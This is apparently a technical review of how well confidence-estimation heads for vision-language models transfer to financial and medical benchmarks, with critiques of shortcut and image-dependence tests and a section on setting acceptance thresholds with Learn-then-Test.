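Khanmohammadi and colleagues' finance study uses three benchmarks in four conditions. FinMME has 11,099 multiple-choice and numerical questions about financial charts and figures. FinChart-Bench has 7,019 true/false, multiple-choice and open questions about charts. MME-Finance is split into two conditions, English and Chinese. The English condition reuses questions from VLCB, so it adds little independent evidence.

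The next table gives AUROC followed by ECE, both in percent, with the answers of all five models pooled. The last row is a baseline that gives every answer a confidence of 0.725, because the five models answered an average of 72.5% of the GQA training questions correctly. This baseline needs no financial labels, and its ECE is the distance between 72.5% and the actual accuracy.

| Method | FinMME | FinChart-Bench | MME-Finance (English) | MME-Finance (Chinese) |
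|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 68.5 / 8.6 | 59.0 / 14.9 | 61.9 / 13.8 | 57.2 / 13.7 |
| InternalInspector | 61.6 / 23.0 | 62.1 / 4.3 | 58.9 / 12.4 | 50.6 / 18.0 |
| SAPLMA | 63.5 / 28.4 | 64.4 / 11.9 | 60.2 / 17.5 | 59.3 / 29.7 |
| CCPS | 56.4 / 34.6 | 57.8 / 19.5 | 53.7 / 30.6 | 47.3 / 37.5 |
| P(True) | 65.8 / 34.9 | 65.0 / 28.5 | 73.7 / 32.5 | 77.4 / 35.3 |
| Self-rating | 61.2 / 50.1 | 57.6 / 34.8 | 62.3 / 49.1 | 60.4 / 58.1 |
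| Prompt ensemble | 62.1 / 42.1 | 69.5 / 24.8 | 66.7 / 37.3 | 66.3 / 46.0 |
| Constant 0.725 | 50.0 / 30.7 | 50.0 / 11.7 | 50.0 / 27.7 | 50.0 / 38.0 |

BICR is the best method on FinMME by both measures. On FinChart-Bench, it ranks answers worse than most other methods and is less well calibrated than the constant score. On MME-Finance, P(True) ranks answers far better than any head in both languages.

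The best method also varies from model to model. Across the twenty combinations of five models and four conditions, P(True) has the highest AUROC in eight, BICR in five, SAPLMA, self-rating and the prompt ensemble in two each, and InternalInspector in one. A bank that picked the method with the best overall average would often miss the one that works best for its own model and documents.

The heads' clearest advantage is that they give high confidence to fewer wrong answers. Self-rating gave a confidence above 0.8 to 87–94% of wrong answers, P(True) to 35–47%, BICR to 2–12%, and InternalInspector to 0.7–9%. But a head can achieve a low share simply by giving few high scores. On Chinese MME-Finance, InternalInspector had the lowest share, but its AUROC was 50.6%, barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

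On English MME-Finance, BICR's Brier score is 0.259, which is worse than the 0.247 that a user who knew the models' average accuracy, 44.8%, would get by giving every answer that confidence. On the Chinese questions, BICR gets 0.251 and such a constant would get 0.226. BICR does beat the constant on FinMME, with 0.224 compared with 0.243. A few dozen labelled answers would give a rough estimate of average accuracy, so on MME-Finance they could be as useful as the transferred head for setting an accurate overall level of confidence, though they would not help rank the answers.

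Performance also depends on the task. The best methods reach an AUROC near 80% on reading text from a figure and in the high 70s on single- and multiple-choice questions. On image captioning, nearly every method scores 69% or lower, and on true/false questions most score near 50%.

### When pooling models changes the result

Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the AUROC of P(True) is lower in Chinese than in English for four of the five models, even though the pooled AUROC is higher in Chinese (77.4%, compared with 73.7% in English).

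The difference comes from pooling answers from models of unequal accuracy. In English, their accuracies range from 28.3% to 57.9%. In Chinese, LLaVA-NeXT-13B drops to 6.9%, while Qwen3-VL-8B stays at 56.8%. A score that gave each answer its model's accuracy, regardless of the question, would have an AUROC of 50% within each model, but about 62% on the pooled English answers and 72% on the pooled Chinese answers. The Chinese figure is higher because most of the correct Chinese answers come from two models and many of the wrong ones come from LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

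P(True) is still strong on English MME-Finance when each model is scored separately. VLCB reports per-model AUROCs from 68.0% to 81.8% on those questions. For Chinese, a similar breakdown matters more than the pooled 77.4%.

### Medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* tests nine estimators on SLAKE, GMAI-MMBench and PATH-VQA. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi set aside half of each dataset for local labels and test on the other half. The results here come from heads trained without those labels. As before, each cell gives AUROC, then ECE, pooled over the five models. The two token scores are not probabilities, so they have no ECE.

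| Method | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 69.5 / 20.3 | 62.7 / 11.3 | 58.9 / 14.9 |
| InternalInspector | 68.1 / 3.1 | 60.3 / 15.2 | 61.4 / 15.5 |
| SAPLMA | 62.8 / 12.9 | 58.0 / 31.0 | 57.5 / 14.3 |
| CCPS | 54.3 / 17.7 | 52.3 / 29.4 | 55.6 / 24.3 |
| Token entropy | 65.8 / – | 62.5 / – | 65.3 / – |
| Token log-likelihood | 65.9 / – | 62.6 / – | 65.1 / – |
| P(True) | 64.6 / 24.0 | 61.7 / 32.4 | 56.1 / 38.5 |
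| Self-rating | 63.2 / 30.1 | 55.7 / 39.1 | 57.3 / 46.8 |
| Prompt ensemble | 63.4 / 15.0 | 60.8 / 31.5 | 64.1 / 34.8 |
| Constant 0.725 | 50.0 / 11.6 | 50.0 / 25.3 | 50.0 / 33.0 |

The highest AUROC is 69.5% on SLAKE, 62.7% on GMAI-MMBench and 65.3% on PATH-VQA. On PATH-VQA, token entropy, which requires no training and no extra run of the model, scores 4 points higher than the best head, InternalInspector. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and the two token scores are nearly tied.

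Some of these AUROCs may partly reflect differences in accuracy between the models. Scoring each answer only by its model's accuracy would give an AUROC of about 61% on SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench and 58% on PATH-VQA, so a pooled AUROC of 62.7% is hard to interpret by itself. VLCB's separate results for each model show that BICR can rank medical answers on GMAI-MMBench, but only weakly, with AUROCs from 59.7% to 64.7%.

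No method is clearly best. None has the highest AUROC in more than five of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and none differs significantly from BICR after correction for multiple comparisons. The methods may still differ, because a test on only fifteen combinations could easily miss a moderate difference.

A head can rank answers well after transfer and still be poorly calibrated. On SLAKE, BICR ranks best, but its ECE is 20.3%, worse than the constant score's. InternalInspector ranks almost as well and has an ECE of 3.1%. BICR's high scores are lower than the actual accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 97.5% of the answers that BICR scored at 0.8 or above were correct.

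The error rate at a given confidence score can vary widely between datasets. For InternVL3.5-14B, answers that BICR scored at 0.8 or above were wrong 4.1% of the time on SLAKE, 21.4% on GMAI-MMBench and 34.6% on PATH-VQA. A hospital that checked the scores on one kind of medical question could not safely assume that they would be as reliable on another.

### What carries over

Heads usually rank answers less well on new benchmarks than on the ones they were trained on. The best heads reach an AUROC of about 76% on new GQA questions and usually between 55% and 70% on medical, financial and college-level ones. The AUROC of DualRead, a head from a different research group, fell from 95.2% on SLAKE to 66.6% on six other medical datasets. These values are above chance, so the heads do learn something that applies to other benchmarks. But P(True) and token entropy, which need no training, often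 do as well or better.

Calibration carries over more often, but this depends heavily on the head. InternalInspector has a lower ECE than the constant score in all seven financial and medical conditions, BICR in five, SAPLMA in four and CCPS in two. In these tests, calibration holds up fairly well only for InternalInspector and BICR, so the general claim that trained heads stay calibrated on new domains is too strong. P(IK), the simplest design, was also badly overconfident on the harder parts of VLCB.

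The untrained methods are also at a disadvantage in these comparisons. The heads learn from 20,000 graded GQA answers, while the tables use the model's P(True) and self-ratings unscaled. Platt scaling on the same 20,000 answers would take almost no compute and would lower many of those inflated scores. The improvement might be limited, because P(True) ranks GQA answers poorly, so Platt scaling would give nearly every answer a score close to the GQA accuracy, roughly as the constant baseline does. But even that baseline has a lower ECE than unscaled P(True) in six of the seven conditions, so much of the gap between heads and untrained methods reflects the lack of rescaling.

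For a user with no local labels, InternalInspector or BICR is the safer choice if someone will read the scores as probabilities. If the scores only decide which answers an expert reviews first, P(True) or token entropy may work as well. None of the studies here shows how to predict which method will work best on a particular model and type of question.

### The model's own accuracy

Confidence scores tend to work less well when the model is weak at the task, which is when users most need a warning. In the finance study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the model's accuracy in each of the twenty combinations with the best AUROC that any of the seven methods reached, and found a correlation of 0.68.

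Lucky guesses could explain part of the relationship between accuracy and AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get 77.5% right, and a confidence score that perfectly separates knowledge from guessing will have an AUROC of 95%. If the model knows only 10%, it will get 32.5% right. Most of its correct answers are now lucky guesses, which look just like the unlucky ones, so the same score has an AUROC of only 65%.

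The correlation needs some care because it uses the best method in each combination, which a user cannot identify without labels and which is often P(True) rather than a head. The twenty points are also not independent, since they come from only five models and four sets of questions. Even so, accuracy accounts for less than half of the variation. DeepSeek-VL2 on MMMU-Pro is a clear exception, where the model is very weak but P(True) ranks its few correct answers well.

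The comparison does not establish that heads will work better on stronger models, because it mixes easy and hard questions as well as weak and strong models. A model that has solved the easy questions will make its remaining mistakes on hard ones, and these mistakes may leave fewer traces in its hidden states.

### What the studies leave untested

All three studies limit answers to 64 tokens, and VLCB also prompts for brief answers. The results here therefore don't show how well a head such as BICR would work when a model reasons for several pages. Such a head uses the model's state at the end of the prompt, and the model can make an error long after that point.

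Transfer to free-form text is almost as uncertain. VLCB tests it with only the 60 questions from LLaVA-in-the-Wild, and BICR's AUROC on them ranges from 52.8% to 77.9% depending on the model. With so few answers, differences of that size mean little. SLAKE and PATH-VQA also contain open questions, but their answers, unlike a long report, are usually short enough for a single correctness label. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they also did not test video, multi-turn conversations, 3D scenes or robots.

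The evidence is also limited to five general-purpose models with public weights and between 8 and 27 billion parameters. The medical study does not include models built for medicine, such as MedGemma. The strongest current commercial models are also missing because outside researchers cannot access their hidden states.

These studies trained every head on GQA alone, so their results measure transfer from only that dataset. A head trained on charts, scans, diagrams and photographs together might do much better on a benchmark left out of its training. Testing this is perhaps the most useful missing experiment, and one of the simplest. Researchers could train on all but one of VLCB's benchmarks and test on the last, using the graded answers that Khanmohammadi and colleagues have already released.

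## What a head learns from questions, images and tasks

A head that works on GQA but fails on pathology slides may have learned mainly which kinds of question the model gets wrong. It may also respond too little to the image, or errors may correspond to different patterns in the hidden states on different tasks. These explanations are compatible, and researchers have tested each separately.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

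In their medical study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a logistic regression whose inputs are the words of the question, with rarer words weighted more heavily, and the benchmark's metadata about the question. It never receives the image, the model's answer or any hidden state. They trained it on 500 labelled questions from SLAKE and 1,250 from each of the other two datasets, and retrained BICR from scratch on the same questions. The table gives the AUROC of each score, pooled over the five LVLMs.

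| Score | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR trained on GQA | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.589 |
| Question text | 0.786 | 0.688 | 0.782 |
| Question text and GQA-trained BICR | 0.813 | 0.705 | 0.795 |
| BICR retrained on local labels | 0.835 | 0.723 | 0.831 |

In the middle rows, the question text alone achieves 80% of the rise from 0.589 to 0.831 on PATH-VQA and about 65% of the rise on the other two datasets, so the whole rise can't be credited to a better use of the hidden states.

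On PATH-VQA, much of this comes from the form of the question. The five LVLMs answered 57.2% of the yes/no questions correctly but only 17.9% of the open ones. A rule that ranks every yes/no answer above every open answer would have an AUROC of about 0.70, higher than any of the nine transferred estimators. On SLAKE, the same rule would reach only about 0.55, so the text classifier must use other patterns there, such as which organ the question mentions. Language may also matter, because half of SLAKE's questions are in Chinese and some LVLMs are much weaker in Chinese.

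The control shows that a higher AUROC after local training does not by itself prove that a head has learned to detect mistakes. It does not show that the question text is more informative than the hidden states, because the text classifier was trained on local labels and the GQA-trained head was not. When trained on the same labels, BICR ranks answers better than the text classifier on all three datasets.

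The control also can't show that the retrained head relies on the kind of question. A head that detected misread images would also give low scores to open pathology questions, because the models make so many mistakes on them, and the two scores would then agree for different reasons.

To measure what the retrained head adds, Khanmohammadi and colleagues refitted the text classifier with and without the head's score and tested both versions on questions left out of the fit. Adding the score raised AUROC by 0.048 on SLAKE, 0.034 on GMAI-MMBench and 0.058 on PATH-VQA. The gain was statistically significant for every LVLM and every sample of labels, but these tests share the same questions, so they are not independent.

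InternalInspector added less, between 0.019 and 0.049. On SLAKE, the retrained InternalInspector ranked answers slightly worse than the question text alone (0.776 compared with 0.786).

The remaining 0.034 to 0.058 cannot be attributed to the image alone, because a list of weighted words leaves out word order and most of the meaning, and the LVLM's hidden state can represent both. A stricter control would train a head on hidden states from runs with a black image. Those states contain the model's full representation of the question but nothing from the original image, and BICR's training method already produces them.

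Adding the GQA-trained head's score to the text classifier raises AUROC by 0.027 on SLAKE, 0.017 on GMAI-MMBench and 0.013 on PATH-VQA (third row of the table). The transferred head therefore adds a little useful information beyond what the words of the question provide.

### Asking the same question about two images

Researchers can rule out the question as a shortcut by keeping it fixed and changing the image, as Xie and colleagues do with CCG-AUC. If $E$ is the set of image pairs where the LVLM is right on the original and wrong on the replacement, and $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the confidence scores for the two, then

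$$\text{CCG-AUC} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_i'] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_i']\Bigr)$$

Suppose the model is asked which organ is abnormal in each of two scans, and it answers "liver" both times but is right only about the first. If the head gives the first answer 0.8 and the second 0.6, the pair counts as 1. If it gives both 0.7, the pair counts as one half. A score based only on the question would be the same for both images in every pair, so its CCG-AUC would be exactly 0.5.

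The strict version keeps only the pairs where the model gives the same answer twice, so a head cannot do well just by learning that some answers, such as "yes", are right more often than others.

The table shows both versions, with the ordinary one first. The last two columns are averages over six medical datasets that the heads were not trained on.

| Score | SLAKE: Qwen3-VL-2B | SLAKE: MedGemma | Other datasets: Qwen3-VL-2B | Other datasets: MedGemma |
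|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.516 / 0.507 | 0.503 / 0.504 | 0.529 / 0.516 | 0.504 / 0.506 |
| P(True) | 0.580 / 0.533 | 0.634 / 0.678 | 0.514 / 0.412 | 0.538 / 0.475 |
| SAPLMA | 0.715 / 0.693 | 0.814 / 0.767 | 0.550 / 0.484 | 0.550 / 0.636 |
| BICR | 0.723 / 0.705 | 0.801 / 0.804 | 0.530 / 0.597 | 0.630 / 0.644 |
| DualRead | 0.784 / 0.738 | 0.819 / 0.786 | 0.624 / 0.561 | 0.634 / 0.683 |

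On SLAKE, all three heads score well above 0.5 even in the strict version, so they have learned more than which questions are hard. Training with black images seems to make little difference. BICR's strict scores are only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than those of SAPLMA, which trains on ordinary runs, and scores vary more than that between training runs.

On the other datasets, which are new to the heads, they respond much less reliably to a change of image, and their AUROC also falls. The strict scores range from 0.484 to 0.683, and some vary by almost 0.2 between training runs. BICR's score of 0.597 for Qwen3-VL-2B is one of the few stable results, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

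A high CCG-AUC does not prove that a head checks the evidence for a particular answer. The set $E$ contains only replacements on which the model fails. If the model does worse on MRI than on CT, many of these replacements will be MRI scans, and a head could score well by giving all MRI scans lower confidence, whatever the question.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A head could also be useful if it gave lower scores to image-invariant answers, which stay the same when an unrelated image replaces the real one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this in all three of their studies and reached conflicting conclusions. In *Grounded or Guessing?* and the finance study, they report that BICR handles such answers better than other estimators, but in the medical study they found that no trained head lowers its confidence on them.

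The tests differ in several ways.

| | General benchmark (VLCB) | Finance | Medical (GMAI-MMBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | One random image | One random image | Three everyday photographs, one at a time |
| What must stay the same | First token | First token | Whole answer, all three times |
| Share of answers that are invariant | 30–63%, depending on the LVLM | About 24–40%, depending on the dataset | 0.1–22%, depending on the LVLM |
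| Comparison | Different estimators on the invariant answers | Different estimators on the invariant answers | Invariant and other answers under the same estimator |

The first-token test counts too many answers as invariant. "The horse is on the left" and "The horse is on the right" begin with the same token, so the test would treat them as the same answer. In POPE, the object in question is rarely in the replacement image, so the right answer for that image is nearly always "no". If the right answer for the original image was also "no", a model that used both images perfectly would give the same answer twice.

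The medical test is much stricter about what counts as the same answer. DeepSeek-VL2 gave the same first token for 62.9% of the VLCB questions but the same whole answer for only 4.0% of the medical ones. Some of this difference must come from the questions. The photographs also make the medical test easy to pass, because a model may notice that a street scene is not a scan and change its answer. A scan from a different patient would be a harder test.

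### What the calibration results support

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared Brier scores on the invariant answers in VLCB. BICR had the lowest score for four of the five LVLMs and was significantly better in 31 of 35 comparisons with other estimators. The four exceptions were all on Gemma-3-27B. The researchers conclude that BICR's advantage is concentrated on the answers its black-image training was meant to address.

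Their own figures do not support this. BICR is better calibrated than P(IK), a similar head trained without black images, but by about as much on invariant answers as on the whole test set. Its Brier score is on average 0.010 lower on invariant answers, and it is also 0.010 lower on the whole test set. The comparison is approximate because the researchers averaged the scores from five training runs only for the invariant answers.

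Invariant answers on VLCB are also more likely to be correct. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 73.5% of them were correct, compared with 65.9% of the rest. Some questions have an obvious answer that happens to be right, so a well-calibrated head should give invariant answers higher confidence on average.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore also looked at a smaller group of wrong invariant answers whose first token had a probability above 0.8. BICR gave these answers the lowest average confidence of any method for four of the five LVLMs. Across all five, its confidence was about 13 points lower than P(IK)'s.

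This group is more relevant, but every answer in it is wrong, so any method that gives low scores will do well. On all invariant answers, most of which are correct, BICR's confidence was already about 9 points lower than P(IK)'s, so only the few points beyond that could reflect an ability to spot confident guesses. Testing that ability would require comparing these mistakes with equally confident mistakes that did depend on the image.

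The finance results have the same weakness. The next table compares the invariant answers with all answers, pooled over the five LVLMs.

| Dataset | Accuracy: invariant | Accuracy: all | BICR's Brier score: invariant | BICR's Brier score: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMME | 42% | 41.8% | 0.235 | 0.224 |
| MME-Finance (English) | 45% | 44.8% | 0.265 | 0.259 |
| MME-Finance (Chinese) | 27% | 34.5% | 0.259 | 0.251 |
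| FinChart-Bench | 61% | 60.8% | 0.257 | 0.262 |

BICR has the lowest Brier score on the invariant answers in the first three datasets, although its lead over P(True) in Chinese is not significant. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that only BICR lowers its confidence when a model answers without using the figure. But they compare estimators only within the invariant group and do not report BICR's average confidence on the other answers, so the test cannot show that its confidence fell.

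In three of the four datasets, the invariant answers are almost exactly as accurate as the full set of answers. A constant score equal to the models' average accuracy would therefore be well calibrated on those answers, even though it uses no information about the image.

BICR has no advantage on the invariant answers in FinChart-Bench. The researchers suggest that a model can answer many of these questions from the text, so the test does not isolate cases where the model fails to use the figure. A simpler explanation is that BICR is poorly calibrated on FinChart-Bench as a whole.

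### Does confidence fall when the image does not matter?

The medical study measures the change in confidence directly. For each LVLM $m$, Khanmohammadi and colleagues subtract the average confidence on invariant answers from the average on all other answers, then average over the LVLMs:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\bar s_m^{\,\text{other}} - \bar s_m^{\,\text{invariant}}\bigr)$$

A positive $D$ means confidence is lower on invariant answers than on the others. Invariant answers were on average 1.71 percentage points less accurate, so a well-calibrated estimator's confidence should be lower on them by about that much.

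| Estimator | Drop in confidence (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 1.36 | 0.62 to 2.09 |
| BICR | −0.72 | −1.65 to 0.20 |
| CCPS | −0.78 | −1.77 to 0.24 |
| InternalInspector | −2.02 | −2.49 to −1.50 |
| SAPLMA | −2.04 | −2.80 to −1.26 |

Only P(True) is significantly less confident on invariant answers. InternalInspector and SAPLMA are more confident on them, and BICR shows no clear change. Retraining on local labels does not help. The average drop was −1.40 points for the retrained BICR and −0.37 for InternalInspector, and neither head's confidence fell significantly with any of the five label samples.

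P(True) may have an advantage because it lets the LVLM compare the image with the finished answer. But the result depends on leaving out Gemma-3-27B, which had only five invariant answers. Including it changes the estimated drop to −0.44 points (interval −6.27 to 7.95). Excluding a model with so few cases is reasonable, but the evidence for P(True) then comes from only four LVLMs and one dataset.

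Of the three tests, this one best shows whether a head detects that an answer does not depend on the image, and it suggests that current heads do not detect this. The practical error is small, however, as BICR's confidence on invariant answers was only about 2.4 points too high relative to its confidence on other answers.

The invariant answers may also not be pure guesses. Around 45% of them were correct, while the LVLMs were only 26.0% accurate on this dataset when given a black image, close to the 23.8% expected from chance. The wording of some questions and options probably gives away the answer. On SLAKE, the test was unusable because only 2.5% of the answers were invariant, and these were more accurate than the rest.

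The results from the three studies are therefore compatible. BICR gives relatively low scores on several difficult benchmarks, which improves its calibration on both invariant and other answers. There is no good evidence that, within a benchmark, its scores identify the answers that the model gave without using the image.

### Using the image is not enough

Even a perfect detector of image use would miss many mistakes, because a model that misreads an image is still using it. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) studied the related problem of whether image use shows that a question can be answered at all. Asked for the name of a horse in a photograph, for example, a model might guess from the horse's appearance, even though nothing in the photograph gives the name.

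Kim and colleagues used a frozen InstructBLIP, an LVLM from 2023, and 10,000 image-question pairs from UNK-VQA, a benchmark of pairs from VQAv2 in which the question or image has been altered. The alterations, such as replacing a word or hiding part of the picture, leave some questions without a clear answer. For each kind of alteration, they chose equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable pairs, so recognizing the alteration doesn't help a classifier predict whether a question is answerable.

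To measure image use, they located the part of the image relevant to the question and filled it with the image's average colour. They then measured how far the probability of the model's original answer $A$ fell:

$$d = c(A \mid \text{original image}) - c(A \mid \text{altered image})$$

The average fall was 0.143, compared with 0.026 for hiding a random area of the same size, so the model clearly used the relevant parts of the images. But the size of the fall did not separate answerable from unanswerable questions (AUROC 0.5004).

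One reason may be that the method found a usable area in only 54.7% of the test images. The others received no mask, so their confidence did not fall, which pulls the AUROC toward 0.5. But the other signals did little better. The AUROC was 0.539 for the model's own answer probabilities and 0.543 for the CLIP similarity between image and question. A small neural network reached 0.772 on its training questions but only 0.515 on the test questions.

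These results are weak evidence against confidence heads in general because the trained classifiers predicted whether a question was answerable, not whether the model's answer was correct. They also used InstructBLIP's image features and a representation of the question, rather than the late hidden state at the end of the prompt that works best in other LVLMs. The more useful lesson for confidence heads is that a score can respond strongly to the right part of an image without measuring whether the image contains enough evidence.

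### Does each task have its own direction?

A linear head's score depends on how far the hidden state lies along the direction of its weight vector $u$. If correct and wrong answers differ along the same direction in every task, a head trained on one task should work on the others. Researchers can compare the heads from tasks A and B by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

$$\cos(u_A, u_B) = \frac{u_A^\top u_B}{\lVert u_A\rVert\,\lVert u_B\rVert}$$

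A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compares linear heads trained on text-only models, using seven datasets that cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of heads had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The heads for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test general knowledge, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and worked well on each other's questions. Across all pairs, heads with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

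The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Many of the heads may therefore share something.

Angles between weight vectors can also mislead. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the scores of two heads is

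$$\frac{u_A^\top \Sigma\, u_B}{\sqrt{u_A^\top \Sigma\, u_A}\,\sqrt{u_B^\top \Sigma\, u_B}}$$

Two heads with orthogonal weights can still give similar scores if the dimensions of the hidden state are correlated, so testing a head on another task is more convincing than measuring the angle between its weights and another head's.

In those tests, Azizian and colleagues trained a head on six of the datasets and applied it to the seventh, where it did substantially worse than a head trained on the seventh dataset. They then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six separate heads, but this also did worse than the head trained on that dataset. A classifier with sixteen small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them did no better than a single linear head trained on the same six datasets.

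### Clusters and directions

Azizian and colleagues also found that hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters, and they suggest that this is why the heads fail to transfer. For a linear head, it can be only part of the reason. Write the hidden state for an answer in task B as $z = \mu_B + \delta$, where $\mu_B$ is the task's average state and $\delta$ is the answer's difference from that average. The head's output before the sigmoid is

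$$u^\top z + b = (u^\top \mu_B + b) + u^\top \delta$$

The part in brackets is the same for every answer in task B. Moving the whole cluster raises or lowers all the scores together, which can ruin their calibration but cannot change their order. A lower AUROC within the task means the head's direction separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

Heads for LVLMs often have both worse calibration and lower AUROC on new benchmarks, so both kinds of change may occur. But most of these heads are small nonlinear networks, which makes the two harder to separate.

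### Training on several datasets

Azizian and colleagues also trained one linear head on all seven datasets together. It performed only slightly worse than the separate heads. A single direction can therefore work for several tasks if the training data includes all of them.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a large benefit from joint training in text-only models. Heads trained on one dataset had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together gave 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion weights. These results agree with those of Azizian and colleagues if the joint training included the dataset under test. Otherwise, the two studies conflict, and training on a broader mix would be a promising way to build heads for unfamiliar tasks.

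Cho and colleagues also found that a very simple rule works almost as well as a trained linear head within a dataset. They reduce the hidden state to between 2 and 8 dimensions and compute the average state of the correct answers, $\mu_c$, and of the incorrect answers, $\mu_w$. The confidence for a new state $x$ depends on which average is closer:

$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_w\rVert}}$$

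On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. If an LVLM's hidden states had the same structure, learning a new direction for each task might require only a few labelled examples.

But Cho and colleagues used prepared answers rather than ones the model wrote. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot obscure the signal. An LVLM's own answers do not come in such pairs, so a head that judges them has to separate signs of a mistake from everything else that differs between easy and hard questions.

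Earlier work also gives some evidence for a shared direction. Azizian and colleagues note that SAPLMA, trained on statements about several subjects, could predict whether statements about a new subject were true. But they cite a later test in which adding negations to such statements reduced accuracy by about 20%. So a head that transfers to a new subject can apparently still lose accuracy when the form of the statement changes.

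### Signs of the same pattern in LVLMs

The transfer results for LVLMs are consistent with task-specific directions but do not test for them directly. The most striking result is that P(IK) and BICR ranked DeepSeek-VL2's answers on MMMU-Pro worse than chance. A direction unrelated to correctness would give an AUROC near 0.5, so what these heads learned from GQA must be partly reversed on MMMU-Pro. The direction itself may have changed, or the heads may have learned a shortcut, such as recognizing a type of question that is easy in GQA and hard in MMMU-Pro.

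In the medical study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues normally retrained BICR from random weights, but they also tried starting from the weights it had learned on GQA. This changed the share of answers that a user could accept with a guaranteed error rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, so what the head had learned on GQA was of little use once local labels were available. This measure cannot show whether GQA training helps when labels are scarce, because with 250 or fewer labelled questions the pooled share was zero on every dataset.

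## How a threshold is set with local labels

A hospital that has graded some of its own model's answers can use them to retrain a head, to decide which scores are high enough to accept, or both. Deciding which scores to accept turns confidence estimation into selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines this as a model that answers, paired with a selector that decides whether to give the answer or abstain. With a confidence score $s$, the selector is usually a threshold $t$:

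$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } s(x) \ge t \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hospital wants to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among the accepted answers below some limit $\alpha$. It has to choose the threshold $t$ using past answers, but the limit should hold for future ones.

### Two simple rules that fail

The simplest rule for setting a threshold needs no labels. If scores were calibrated, accepting every answer that scores at least 0.8 would keep the error rate at or below 20%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this in their medical study with BICR and InternalInspector, both trained on GQA, for five LVLMs and three datasets. In two of the 30 combinations, no answer reached 0.8. In 12 of the other 28, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong, and in the worst case, 72.3% were wrong.

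A fixed threshold can also be too strict. For Qwen3-VL-8B on SLAKE, a fixed threshold of 0.8 on BICR's scores accepted only 15.4% of the answers, nearly all of them correct. A threshold set with local labels accepted 53.8% and still kept the error rate below 20%.

Another way to set the threshold is to use labelled answers and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this with label sets of different sizes and checked each threshold on separate test questions. The error rate among accepted test answers exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases (53%). With a 10% limit, it exceeded the limit in 350 of 514 cases (68%).

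Chance explains most of these failures. A tuned threshold usually has an observed error rate just under the limit, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Searching through hundreds of thresholds makes failure more likely, because the search tends to pick one whose error rate on the sample is low by chance. More labels help, but even with half of each dataset used as labels, the tuned threshold still failed in 14 of 36 cases, with error rates of up to 27.7%.

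An independent study, *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It tested LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 claims that an object appears in a photograph, and split the claims at random into calibration and test halves 300 times. A system with a tuned threshold exceeded its limit on 47–55% of the splits, depending on the limit.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats every threshold as unsafe until the labelled answers provide strong evidence that it is safe. The method works with any model and any score.

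1. Choose an error limit $\alpha$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of breaking it, such as 20% and 5%.
2. List $m$ candidate thresholds without looking at the labels.
3. For each candidate, count the labelled answers it accepts, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
4. Compute an upper bound $U$ on the candidate's true error rate, allowing a chance of only $\delta/m$ that the bound is too low.
5. Use the lowest threshold with $U \le \alpha$. If there is none, accept nothing.

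For answers that are either right or wrong, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, suits step 4:

$$U = \max\bigl\{\,r : P(\text{Bin}(n, r) \le k) \ge \delta/m\,\bigr\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n, r)$ is the number of errors among $n$ independent answers when each is wrong with probability $r$. *COIN* (2025) explains the bound as the largest true error rate under which the observed result would still be plausible.

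Dividing $\delta$ by $m$ is the Bonferroni correction. Each unsafe threshold has a chance of at most $\delta/m$ of passing by luck, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $\delta$. The user can therefore pick any threshold that passes, even after looking at the results.

When Xu and colleagues used the exact bound without the correction, the error rate on the test half exceeded the limit on 11–21% of the splits, more than the 10% chance of failure they had allowed. When they added the correction, the error rate stayed within the limit on every split.

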